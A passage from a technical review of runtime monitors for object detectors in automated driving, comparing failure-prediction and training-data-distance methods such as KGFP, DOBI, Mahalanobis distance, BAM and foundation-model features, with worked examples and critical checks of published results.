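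Rahman and colleagues' simplest baseline used a high number of confident boxes as the warning signal, because they supposed that crowded frames might be harder. On KITTI with the larger backbone, its AUROC was only 0.110. Using a low count as the warning instead would give 0.890, which is better than the learned monitor's 0.846. This may be because a single miss lowers the mAP of a nearly empty frame much more than that of a full one. The reversed count would be far weaker on BDD100K, at about 0.63, and hardly better than guessing in two of the four cross-dataset tests. The learned features did better in all of those, so they carry information beyond the number of boxes, but a new monitor should still have to outperform the reversed count.

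For display, the researchers also calculated mAP over a sliding window of ten frames, and it repeatedly fell below a fixed limit during a drive. The window smooths out some of the variation between single frames and shows more clearly whether the detector is performing poorly over several frames in a row. The monitor itself evaluated one frame at a time.

### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

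A low mAP can come from a badly placed box or a false alarm, but in many systems the main worry is a missed person. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore train a monitor (KGFP) to predict whether the detector has missed anyone. They label an image "unsafe" if at least one person has no matching box with overlap and confidence of at least 0.5. An image with one person missed out of twenty gets the same label as an image whose only person is missed.

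The monitor combines features from three levels of the detector YOLOv8 with a description of the same image by DINO, a general vision network that learned from images without labels. The detector's features pass through attention layers, which add information from the DINO description. Two small networks then convert the features and the description into one vector of 64 numbers each. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training makes the angle smaller for safe images and larger for unsafe ones. The trained monitor accepts an image if the score is at least 0.843, meaning an angle of about 32.5 degrees or less.

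Zimmermann and colleagues chose this design partly because two random directions in a 64-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically within about 0.125 of zero, far below the threshold. If an unfamiliar image produced unrelated vectors, the monitor would therefore reject it by default. However, unfamiliar images are not guaranteed to produce unrelated vectors, and only tests can show how often they do.

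The researchers used 64,115 COCO images with people to train the monitor and choose its threshold, and 2,693 others to test it. They set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning the monitor rejects 5% of the images in which the detector has found everyone. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the full test set and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929.

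Recall rises because the monitor rejects the hard images, not because the detector finds more people. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images the monitor rejects, but their recall figures give a lower limit on the share of people in those images. The people found in accepted images cannot outnumber all the people found, so the accepted images contain at most 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of the people present. The rejected images therefore contain at least 24% of the people, and a vehicle would need another way to handle those images.

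The detector had also trained on the COCO images used to produce the monitor's labels and set its threshold. Detectors usually make fewer mistakes on images they trained on, so the monitor's labels and threshold probably reflected fewer failures than the detector would make on new images. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the monitor's labels from images the detector had not trained on.

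Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the monitor, with the same threshold, on six sets of unusual images from a collection called COCO-O. All figures are percentages of the people present:

| Images | All images | Accepted by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3 | 84.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 36.2 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 |
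| Cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 11.9 |

The monitor still helps on all six, but much less. Recall in accepted images averages 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without the monitor, and the average AUROC falls to 0.803. The paper's conclusion reports a recall of 85% for both COCO and new visual domains, which contradicts these results. Bad weather is the most relevant of the six for driving, where tattoos and cartoons rarely appear. There, the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the images the monitor accepted.

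Comparisons with simpler designs indicate that most of KGFP's gain comes from combining labelled failures with both the detector's features and the DINO description. Three methods that only measure how unusual the detector's features are raised recall on COCO to about 65%, barely above the detector alone, but they were trained only on safe images, whereas KGFP was also trained on labelled failures. A classifier trained with the same labels but using only the DINO description reached 69.1%. Another classifier, which used both kinds of features, reached 83.7%, and using KGFP's cosine instead of that classifier adds less than one point. KGFP also needs a second large network to run beside the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to add considerable delay, which they have not yet measured.

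### Predicting recall at every threshold

KGFP assumes a fixed confidence threshold for the detector. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) instead presents a monitor, DOBI, that predicts how the detector would perform at any threshold. DOBI takes one image and estimates complete curves for recall, precision and false boxes under the present conditions. A developer could read recall off the curve at the system's threshold and subtract it from the validated recall to get a MoDALAS level.

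The training data come from degraded images, as in the York method. Becker and colleagues took COCO images of people and applied 17 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog, compression and pixelation, each at three strengths. They ran a small detector, YOLOv10-Nano, on all the images and measured its curves for each of 18 conditions, the 17 kinds of damage plus clear images. Each image's training target was the set of curves for its condition. The monitor takes pooled features from three levels of the detector and predicts the curves at 16 thresholds, with smooth interpolation between them. By design, predicted recall and false boxes never increase as the threshold rises.

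If an image could come from several conditions, training leads the monitor to predict roughly the average of their curves, weighted by probability. For example, if an image has a 70% chance of coming from a condition with 50% recall and a 30% chance of coming from one with 80% recall, the best prediction is 59%, although neither condition has that recall. A system that must guard against the worse case would need the two possible recalls separately.

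Becker and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,650 images in 52 versions each, against a baseline that always returned the average curves. The mean error of the precision-recall curve was 0.054 for the monitor and 0.128 for the baseline, though the monitor did worse than the baseline in four of the 18 conditions. An error of 0.054 does not translate directly into an error in recall at a given threshold, but it is about as large as the five-point width of "degraded", so a level derived from the curves could easily be wrong near a limit.

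The curves can also serve to adjust the threshold while the system runs. Becker and colleagues chose the threshold with the best predicted F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Choice of threshold | Mean F1 over the 18 conditions |
|---|---|
| Best threshold for clear images | 0.6407 |
| One threshold from the average curves | 0.6536 |
| Threshold predicted from each image | 0.6604 |
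| Best threshold for each condition, known from the test labels | 0.6620 |

The monitor achieves nearly all of the possible improvement, but that improvement is small. About two thirds of it comes from using a single lower threshold for all conditions, which needs no monitor. The predicted thresholds raised overall recall from 51.2% with the clear-image threshold to 56.6%, but they also raised false boxes per image from 0.148 to 0.327. With a limit of 0.1 false boxes per image, the uncorrected predictions exceeded the limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions on average. After a correction based on labelled validation images, the predictions stayed within the limit in all 18.

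A monitor could also recognise the condition and look up its stored curves. Becker and colleagues tested this, and on the 18 familiar conditions the stored curves were more accurate than DOBI's. They then trained both methods on 307 conditions with varying strengths and tested them on 650 new pairs of effects. A finer version of DOBI, with 32 thresholds, had a lower average error and made fewer large errors, although it was better than the lookup in only 46% of the pairs. For new strengths of a familiar effect, the lookup was better in 98% of cases. A project that expects a few well-known conditions can therefore use the simpler lookup, while DOBI is better suited to unfamiliar mixtures.

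DOBI predicts the detector's performance under a condition, so it can also average over several images. With 32 independent images from the same condition, the error fell from 0.053 to 0.044, and more images hardly helped. Successive frames from a car are far from independent, so on a real drive the monitor would probably need more than 32 frames for the same gain. Monitors trained on real differences of scene and time of day in BDD100K also beat the average curves, but they improved the choice of threshold only slightly.

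### A list of bad conditions that people can read

Of these monitors, only Enlil provides a reason that a safety engineer could write into an operating manual, in the form of its estimated context. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) proposes a monitor made of readable rules. Its inputs are the annotated weather, road type and time of day, and image measurements such as brightness, contrast and blur.

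The monitor sorts frames into groups with similar conditions, each with a typical example called the prototype. A frame's degree of membership in a group falls from 1 at the prototype to 0.5 at a distance equal to the group's spread and 0.2 at twice that distance. The method is called "fuzzy" because membership is gradual. For each group, the monitor learns a rule that predicts whether the detector will make a mistake. It learns from one frame at a time and creates a new group when a frame fits none of the existing ones, so developers can extend it as new data arrive.

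Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 BDD100K images and the results of a YOLOv5 detector. It formed ten groups and rated two as unreliable. One represents very dark images of city streets on clear nights, the other city streets by day under an overcast sky, with particular values of brightness and contrast. The researchers wrote both exclusions into a formal description of the operational design domain, which is hard to do with the output of an ordinary neural network. The remaining groups are reliable only by comparison, since they calculated a misperception rate of about 23% for them in their safety analysis.

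The fuzzy monitor did badly as an alarm on the road. In the permitted conditions, it caught a misperception in 1.75% of the test frames and failed to catch one in 39.7%, so it caught only about 4% of misperceptions. A monitor that raised alarms at random caught about half. In the most important case, a stopped car ahead, the fuzzy monitor caught none of the dangerous misses. Its strength was that it raised few false alarms, in 1.4% of frames compared with 23.6% for the random monitor.

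Salvi and colleagues nevertheless report in the abstract that the monitor increased safety more than the other methods tested. They attribute the low gain to the earlier exclusion of the bad conditions, which left little for the monitor to catch. That is hard to reconcile with detector errors in about 41% of the remaining frames. Another problem with the comparison is that caught and uncaught errors add up to between 40% and 47% of frames, depending on the monitor. The total should be the same for every monitor because the detector was the same.

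The rules are still useful before release, when engineers decide where a system may operate. On the road, the vehicle would also need information about the weather and road type, which human annotators supplied in the experiment. A learned weather classifier could do this instead, but it would make its own errors.

### What each method needs and returns

| Method | Needed for training | Needed from the detector in use | Returns |
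|---|---|---|---|
| Enlil (Langford) | Weather simulation, annotated images | Nothing | Estimated context and category |
| York method (Vardal and colleagues) | Image filters, labelled images | Nothing | Safety level |
| Per-frame mAP (Rahman and colleagues) | Annotated images | Features from one layer | Probability of a bad frame |
| KGFP (Zimmermann and colleagues) | Images with annotated people | Features from three levels | Score for a missed person |
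| DOBI (Becker and colleagues) | Image filters, annotated images | Features from three levels | Curves for recall, precision and false boxes |
| Fuzzy monitor (Salvi and colleagues) | Annotated images with weather, road type and time of day | Nothing | Verdict and a readable rule |

All six methods need annotated images to establish when the detector was wrong. Simulation can turn one clear annotated image into 52 images under known conditions, and the original boxes remain valid. However, the quality of the simulation limits how good the monitor can be, and the monitor has no examples of conditions that nobody simulated. Training on the detector's natural mistakes avoids unrealistic weather, but severe conditions are rare in ordinary datasets, so the monitor may have too few examples of them to learn from.

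The choice of monitor will often depend on access to the detector. Developers can record even a closed detector's results on altered images, which is enough for Enlil or the York method but not for KGFP or DOBI. If the detector's internal features are available, Rahman and colleagues' monitor and DOBI add only a small network to the vehicle's computing load, whereas KGFP also has to run DINO.

The published scores do not show which monitor is best, because they come from different tasks and images. Langford's 88.3% is the accuracy of a three-way choice in simulated fog, Vardal and colleagues' 92% comes from small pictures of signs, and Zimmermann and colleagues' AUROC of 0.929 comes from everyday photographs. Monitors that predict a condition are the best fit for a MoDALAS level, because that level is an average over many images. KGFP predicts the right thing for a warning that the detector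 has just missed a person, and its result on COCO is the strongest evidence so far that a monitor can learn to make that prediction.

Each of these monitors is tied to a particular detector. Retraining the detector changes its errors, so a condition that used to compromise it may become harmless. Retraining can also change the detector's internal features, which makes a feature-based monitor's input differ from its training data even in ordinary conditions. The developers then have to measure the new detector's performance and retrain the monitor before releasing the two together.

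## How is an input's distance from the training data measured?

A distance score increases as an input becomes less like the detector's training images. Developers compute it from the training data they already have, so they don't need examples of poor performance, as they would for a monitor that learns from the detector's mistakes. The score measures only unfamiliarity, so developers need separate tests to link it to missed objects.

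### Why not compare the pixels?

The obvious method is to subtract one image from another pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This Euclidean distance works poorly on photographs because it can be larger for a slight change in lighting than for the loss of an object. In a greyscale frame of 640 by 352 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, brightening the whole scene by 5 levels, which few people would notice, gives a distance of 5 × √225,280, or about 2,370. Removing a distant pedestrian who covers 300 pixels and differs from the road behind by 50 levels gives a distance of 50 × √300, or about 870, little more than a third as much.

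Statistical models of whole images have a related weakness. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that such a model may assign a low probability to a clean image of a new scene and a fairly high probability to a degraded image, because its fine texture resembles that of the training images.

Most methods therefore compare learned features. A neural network turns each image into a list of, say, 768 numbers, and it is trained to give similar numbers to images with similar content. A small change in brightness should hardly affect these numbers, while a new kind of object should change them noticeably.

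Distances computed from a detector's features do not always work better than scores computed from pixels. Becker and colleagues tested several scores on COCO photographs that they damaged with noise, blur, weather effects and compression at five strengths. BRISQUE, a 2012 picture-quality score computed directly from pixels, separated clean from damaged images with an AUROC of 0.747 at the mildest strength and 0.825 at the strongest. The two standard distances described below, computed from features of the detector YOLOv10, did worse at every strength. A likely reason is that a detector learns to find the same car in good and bad pictures, so its training suppresses traces of noise and blur in its features, and a distance can only detect changes that its features preserve.

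### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

Suppose the network turns each image into a vector z. The developers compute the vectors of all training images once, along with their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image is

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each departure from the mean according to the training data's spread in that direction. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1 and a mean at the origin, images at (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have a Euclidean distance of 4 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(16/4) = 2 and √(16/1) = 4, because the first image is two standard deviations from the mean and the second is four. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 14% of the training images have a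 larger Mahalanobis distance than the first image, but only about one in 3,000 has a larger one than the second.

The matrix also accounts for features that vary together. Suppose brightness and contrast each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that bright images usually have high contrast. An image two units above the mean in both has a distance of 2.1. An image two units above the mean in brightness and two below it in contrast has a distance of 6.3, although neither value would be remarkable alone.

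With hundreds of features, distances such as 2 and 4 no longer have this simple meaning. The average squared distance of the training images equals the number of features, so with 768 features an ordinary image lies about 28 from the mean. Developers have to set the alarm level by measuring the distances of ordinary images that they did not use to calculate μ and Σ.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training data form a single cluster around their mean. For example, if three night images have the values −11, −10 and −9 on a single feature and three day images have 9, 10 and 11, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10. An image with the value 0 is unlike any of the training images but gets a distance of 0, the lowest possible, while an ordinary day image at 10 gets a distance of about 1.

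Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this error by measuring how far the new vector is from the k-th closest training vector:

dₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, the strange image at 0 is 9 away from its nearest neighbour, and a new day image at 10.4 is only 0.4 away. The value of k sets how many similar training images it takes for a new image to count as familiar. If k is 1, a single foggy training image is enough to make similar fog count as familiar, even though a detector learns little from one example. Raising k to 50 means that fifty such images are needed. The disadvantage of using nearest neighbours is the storage and computing time. A hundred thousand vectors of 768 numbers take up about 300 megabytes, and a simple program compares every new image with all of them. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean and the matrix, which take up less than 3 megabytes.

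Neither distance was usable as an alarm on the damaged COCO images. Becker and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean images caused a false alarm. The Mahalanobis distance then missed 80% of the mildly damaged images and 57% of the most strongly damaged ones, while the nearest-neighbour distance missed 83% and 66%. However, the nearest-neighbour distance had the higher AUROC at every damage strength (0.789 against 0.746 at the strongest), so choosing by AUROC alone would select the method that misses more damaged images at this false-alarm rate.

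### Comparing a window of inputs

A monitor can also collect inputs for a while and compare the group with the training data. *SafeML* (2020) describes a method for classifiers that stores the statistical distribution of each class in the training data during development. In operation, the method fills a buffer with new inputs, estimates each class's distribution again and measures how much it differs from the stored one. The system continues if the difference is small, and switches to another approach or calls a person if it is large. Because the new inputs have no labels, the method has to group them by the classes the classifier predicts, and these may be wrong if the classifier has begun to fail.

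The comparison uses the empirical distribution function F(x), the share of values in a sample that are no greater than x. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two such functions:

D = max |F_training(x) − F_window(x)|

Suppose that four training images have average brightness values of 20, 30, 40 and 70, and four images in the window have 50, 60, 80 and 90:

| Brightness x | Training share up to x | Window share up to x | Gap |
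|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distance is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two samples of four from the same population would differ by at least this much about 23% of the time. With 100 independent values in each sample, even a distance of about 0.19 would be unusual. The buffer therefore has to be fairly long, and longer for video, because successive frames are not independent.

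*SafeML* covers other distances between distribution functions, including the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two curves (30 brightness levels in the example). Its advantage is that it keeps growing as the samples move apart, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance stays at 1 once they no longer overlap.

SafeML compares a group of images with the training data and cannot assess a single image. One image of something entirely new in a window of 100 can change the distribution function by at most 0.01. SafeML can also report a large distance for familiar images. Suppose that 20% of the training images come from night drives and all of these are darker than any day image. A window from an ordinary night drive then has a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.8 in brightness, although the training data contains plenty of images like each one in the window. A vehicle's last hundred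 frames are never a representative sample of all the training data, so a developer would have to compare them with the matching part of it. The distance is also computed on one feature at a time, so it can miss a new combination of individually normal values, such as the bright image with low contrast.

SafeML's published tests used artificial two-feature datasets and simulated network traffic, with no camera images or object detectors. On one artificial dataset, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version estimated an accuracy of 77% for a linear classifier whose accuracy in the worst of ten test rounds was 51%. For the other four classifiers, it estimated about 93%, while their accuracy in the worst rounds ranged from 97% to almost 100%. The largest error was therefore an overestimate for the least accurate classifier, where a warning was most needed. Comparing distributions is a sound idea, but these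 results do not show that it works for a camera system.

### An unfamiliar image or an unfamiliar object

A detector may return twenty boxes for one image, so either the whole image or a single object in it can be unfamiliar. Fog can make the whole image unfamiliar, while a deer can be unfamiliar even on a type of street that is common in the training data.

Image-level methods often average features over the whole frame, which makes small objects hard to notice. If a network divides a frame of 640 by 352 pixels into 880 cells of 16 by 16 pixels, a deer that covers four cells contributes less than half a per cent of the average. Object-level methods compute a distance for each box from that box's features, so the rest of the frame doesn't dilute the deer's contribution. But if the detector doesn't draw a box around the deer, these methods compute no distance for it, just as the detector gives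 it no confidence score.

The most useful figure for comparing methods is the miss rate at 5% false alarms, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Several papers call this FPR95. Becker and colleagues use a similar name, FPR@95TPR, for the share of clean images that cause an alarm when the monitor catches 95% of damaged ones. The two measures can differ widely. For mild damage, their own monitor misses 26% of damaged images at a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would need a 57% false-alarm rate to catch 95% of them.

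### Activation intervals for whole images

In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues (2022) built an early image-level monitor for PolyYolo, a detector trained on the German street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset. They recorded the activations of the detector's last hidden layers on 500 training images and computed the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each neuron i. Each neuron's normal interval runs from μᵢ − kσᵢ to μᵢ + kσᵢ, with k close to 2 so that the interval should contain about 95% of the training values.

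An earlier version for classifiers kept separate intervals for each class. Separate intervals make little sense for a detector, because one image can contain both a car and a pedestrian, and most neurons respond to neither. Hashemi and colleagues therefore used one set of intervals for all images, which also means that each frame needs only one check.

An image's score is the share of neurons outside their intervals. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers computed this score for 100 further Cityscapes images, the calibration set. The p-value of a new image is the proportion of calibration images with a score at least as high, and the alarm goes off if it is below the chosen limit of 0.05. For example, if 3 of the 100 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, its p-value is 0.03 and the alarm goes off.

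Hashemi and colleagues tested the monitor on two layers, each with 100 images per condition. It gave false alarms on 3 new Cityscapes images with one layer and 6 with the other. It flagged 91 or 92 images with moderate random noise, depending on the layer, and all the images with strong noise. With the weakest noise it flagged only 7 or 9, hardly more than with no noise. They call the weakest noise less critical because PolyYolo still found large objects in their example picture, but elsewhere in the paper they say it causes a huge drop in detections.

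The monitor also flagged every one of 100 images from KITTI and 100 from A2D2, two other driving datasets. Hashemi and colleagues count these as correct alarms because the images come from outside Cityscapes. But KITTI also shows a German city from a moving car. An alarm on every image may mean that the monitor responds to the camera or the image processing. If so, a carmaker that changed camera suppliers would get a permanent alarm. The paper does not report how well PolyYolo performed on KITTI, so readers cannot tell whether the alarms were useful. It also gives no running time.

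This work introduced one of the first activation monitors for detectors, but newer methods perform better. In the tests on damaged COCO images, a more recent related method that compares histograms of activations missed 89% of mild cases and 40% of the strongest at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best method missed 26% and 9%, respectively.

### Boxes around familiar objects

At the object level, Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, use a similar idea but allow many regions for each class. Their detector is a Faster R-CNN, which first proposes up to 1,000 regions of the image and then classifies each one. For every object that it detects in its training images, the method records 1,024 activations from the last layer before the output. It sorts the vectors of each class into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, with the lowest and highest value of every feature as its sides. (These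 boxes lie in the space of features and have nothing to do with the rectangles in the picture.)

A feature value inside its interval [aᵢ, bᵢ] adds nothing to the distance, and a value outside adds the gap to the nearer end. If a box runs from 1 to 3 on one feature and from 2 to 5 on another, an object at (4, 1) is at a distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the box. The distance to a class is the smallest distance to any of its boxes. The developers enlarge the boxes until they contain 95% of familiar objects. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection that falls outside every box of its predicted class.

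Wu and colleagues use many boxes because one class rarely forms a single round cloud. Pedestrians, for instance, may form several separate groups. A box also includes its corners even if no training object lies there, and using small clusters reduces this problem. If two features always rise and fall together, one large box around all the points still accepts an object that is high on one feature and low on the other.

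The researchers compared BAM with VOS, a method from 2022 that trains the detector with artificial outliers. They trained detectors with three different backbones on KITTI or BDD100K and took unfamiliar objects from COCO, OpenImages and PASCAL VOC, three collections of general photographs. Miss rates at 5% false alarms were:

| Detector's training data | VOS, average | BAM, average | BAM, range |
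|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 10.9% | 5.4% | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| BDD100K | 41.4% | 32.7% | 8.5% to 47.7% |

BAM did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, without changes to the detector. But the familiar and unfamiliar objects in this test differ in almost every way, including their surroundings and how people photographed them. A deer on an ordinary road would probably be harder to recognise as new than an object in a holiday photograph.

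A 5% false-alarm rate per object is high for a vehicle. If the errors were independent, the monitor would reject at least one object in about 40% of frames with ten correctly detected objects. A system that deleted the rejected boxes would therefore miss real pedestrians.

The extra computing time depends on the number of boxes. On KITTI, BAM raised the time per image from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. On BDD100K, where the class "car" alone had 7,000 boxes, it rose from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, an increase of more than 10%. The 1.65% overhead given in the paper's introduction matches neither measurement.

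### Features from a model trained on far more data

Because a detector's own features reflect a limited training set, Keser and colleagues used large pre-trained models in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They passed the Cityscapes training images through CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and the image part of Grounding DINO, then tried five ways of modelling the resulting features. Each monitor gives one score for the whole image.

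The two simplest measures use the cosine of the angle between feature vectors. One averages the cosine between the new image and every training image, and the other takes the cosine between the new image and the mean training vector. Keser and colleagues present the second as a faster substitute because it needs only one comparison per image, but the first can be just as fast. Its average cosine equals the dot product of the new image's vector and the mean training vector, provided every vector is scaled to length 1 before the mean is taken. Both measures therefore compare an image with a single centre, which works poorly when the training data form separate groups.

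The other three can describe more complicated shapes. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data. A Gaussian mixture describes them as several overlapping clouds. A normalising flow, the most flexible, learns a reversible function g that transforms the training features into a standard normal distribution. The density at a new feature vector f is then

p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) · |det J(f)|

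Here N is the standard normal density, and J, the matrix of derivatives of g, corrects for how g stretches or compresses the space. If there is only one feature and g subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the result is a bell curve. If g is a neural network, the density can fit several clusters and curved shapes, and a low density indicates an unfamiliar image.

For Grounding DINO, the choice of model mattered enormously. On synthetic objects inserted into Cityscapes images, comparison with the mean vector missed 82% at 5% false alarms, and the flow missed 2%. The two best-known feature extractors in the benchmark, each with a flow, had these miss rates in per cent:

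| Test images | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road (Lost and Found) | 16 | 37 |
| Synthetic objects | 2 | 43 |
| Light synthetic fog | 36 | 67 |
| Denser synthetic fog | 0 | 21 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5 | 47 |
| Real fog (ACDC) | 8 | 4 |
| Real night (ACDC) | 2 | 23 |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 35 | 22 |
| Real snow (ACDC) | 4 | 3 |

Grounding DINO is much better than CLIP at detecting new objects, even though its score covers the whole image, and it is also better at detecting synthetic weather. CLIP does better on real fog, rain and snow, but each model misses more than a fifth of the rainy images. A smaller version of Grounding DINO missed 20% of the synthetic objects, compared with 2% for the larger version.

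These results are strong compared with those of seven older methods that Keser and colleagues applied to a street-scene network trained on Cityscapes. The nearest-neighbour method missed between 78% and 94% in four tests. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, missed 6% in the denser fog and none in synthetic rain, but it missed 94% of the synthetic objects. Part of the improvement comes from broader pre-training. The type of network used in the larger Grounding DINO, when trained only on the ImageNet photograph collection, missed 44% of the real obstacles and 53% of the synthetic objects, even with a flow.

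The figures may be better than a monitor would achieve on the road, for two reasons. First, the published comparison shows the versions of each model that scored best on the test, but a developer would have to choose a version before seeing the unfamiliar images. Second, the ACDC weather images and the clear Cityscapes images come from different datasets, so the monitor could separate them partly by camera or place. The synthetic fog avoids this second problem because it is added to the same kind of Cityscapes images that serve as the familiar ones. In that test, the best monitor still missed about a third of the images with light fog.

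The monitor must also run a second large network for every frame, and the benchmark gives no timings for this.

### A distance trained to register image damage

In February 2026, the Fraunhofer group that built DOBI published a monitor with a narrower purpose. It is designed to detect image damage, such as blur, noise and compression, regardless of what the image shows. Becker and colleagues attach a small network to the feature layers of an existing detector and train this network using damaged images.

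To train the extra network, a program draws a random sequence of effects, such as blur followed by compression, and applies it to two different photographs. The network learns to give these two images similar vectors, even if one shows a kitchen and the other a street, and to give different vectors to images with other kinds of damage. To make the task harder, the program also crops each damaged image to its middle and enlarges the result, which lowers the resolution but keeps most of the content. The network has to treat these copies as different as well. The researchers call the resulting arrangement of vectors a degradation manifold.

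They then average the vectors of clean COCO training images to get a reference vector μ. If z is the vector of a new image and both have length 1, the score is

S = 1 − z · μ

This distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The formula is no more complex than the simplest one in the foundation-model benchmark. A single centre is enough here because training has moved clean images of all kinds close together.

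With YOLOv10 as the detector, the monitor's AUROC on damaged COCO images rose from 0.886 at the mildest strength to 0.971 at the strongest. The same cosine distance on the detector's original features gave 0.636 and 0.804. Most of the gain for mild damage comes from training on damaged images, since an ordinary classifier trained to tell clean images from damaged ones reached 0.854. At the strongest level that classifier reached 0.902, so the more elaborate training contributes more there. Like the monitors trained on simulated weather, this monitor therefore depends partly on which effects its developers included in training, and not only on distance from the training data. However, most of the test effects came from a different collection than the training effects.

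That dependence shows in real weather. The first AUROC in each row comes from a monitor trained without weather effects, and the second from one trained with synthetic weather effects such as snow and fog:

| Real images | Without weather effects | With weather effects |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, BDD100K | 0.650 | 0.885 |
| Heavy rain, Seeing Through Fog | 0.788 | 0.867 |
| Dense fog, Seeing Through Fog | 0.774 | 0.815 |
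| Heavy snow, Seeing Through Fog | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| Light snow, DSERT-RoLL | 0.513 | 0.810 |

Becker and colleagues removed ambiguous rainy images from the first two datasets, such as those where a wet road was the only sign of rain, so a vehicle on the road would meet harder cases. An average over many effects can also hide a complete failure on one. When the researchers darkened COCO images, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, for the first four of five darkening levels and rose to 0.981 only at the fifth. A developer who wants a warning at dusk would need a separate brightness check.

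A change of location affects the monitor less than it affects activation intervals. Clean images from several driving datasets are close to the clean COCO images, and on KITTI, which was not used in training, the monitor separated clean from damaged images with an AUROC of 0.942 or more. Becker and colleagues still advise that a new camera may require a new threshold. Because the monitor ignores content, it cannot be expected to flag a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

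It also adds little processing time. Over 5,000 images, it added 0.67 milliseconds to the detector's 4.87 milliseconds. The added time was about 4% of the total processing time, including image preparation.

### Familiar to the detector or to another model?

Every distance needs a reference set, and the methods differ both in the images they use and in the network that describes them:

| Method | Reference data | Source of the features | What it judges |
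|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeML* | The classifier's training data | Input variables | A window of inputs |
| Activation intervals (Hashemi and colleagues) | 500 of the detector's training images | The detector | An image |
| BAM (Wu and colleagues) | Objects found in the detector's training images | The detector | A detected object |
| Foundation-model monitor (Keser and colleagues) | Cityscapes training images | CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 or Grounding DINO | An image |
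| Degradation manifold (Becker and colleagues) | Clean COCO training images | The detector, with an extra trained network | An image |

Measuring distance in the detector's own features has the advantage of describing the image as the detector processes it. But the detector can give an unfamiliar object familiar features. If it gives a zebra nearly the same features as a horse, no formula applied to those features can recover the difference. Features from a broadly trained model may distinguish the two, but they may also reflect differences that have no effect on the detector, such as an unusual style of building.

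Retraining the detector means rebuilding the reference for BAM or the activation intervals, but a foundation-model monitor can stay the same if the training images have not changed. It can also monitor a supplier's closed detector, but only if the supplier provides the training images or their feature vectors. A carmaker without them has to use its own validation images instead. The score then measures distance from the conditions in which the carmaker tested the detector, which may be more useful for safety because those are the conditions in which recall was measured.

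## Does greater distance from the training data mean worse detection?

Distance from the training data is a fair guide to how a detector performs across different conditions, but a poor guide to whether it has made a mistake in a particular image. The argument for using a distance score as a safety monitor has three premises:

1. On inputs that resemble the training data, the detector performs as well as it did in validation.
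2. On inputs that do not resemble the training data, it performs worse.
3. The score measures the kind of resemblance that matters to the detector.

An input can be near or far, and the detector can be right or wrong about it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a simple distance monitor on a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their 2,212 ordinary test images divide as follows (the road examples are only illustrations):

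| Input | Detector | Example from the road | Share of runway images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Right | A pedestrian in full view on a clear day | 64.8% |
| Near | Wrong | A pedestrian half hidden by a parked car on the same street | 16.1% |
| Far | Right | A lorry in thin haze | 15.0% |
| Far | Wrong | A pedestrian in thick fog | 4.1% |

The monitor rejects the far images, which make up 19.1% of all images (4.1% that would have caused an error and 15.0% that the detector had handled correctly). About four fifths of the errors are in images that the monitor accepts as familiar.

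### Errors in familiar images

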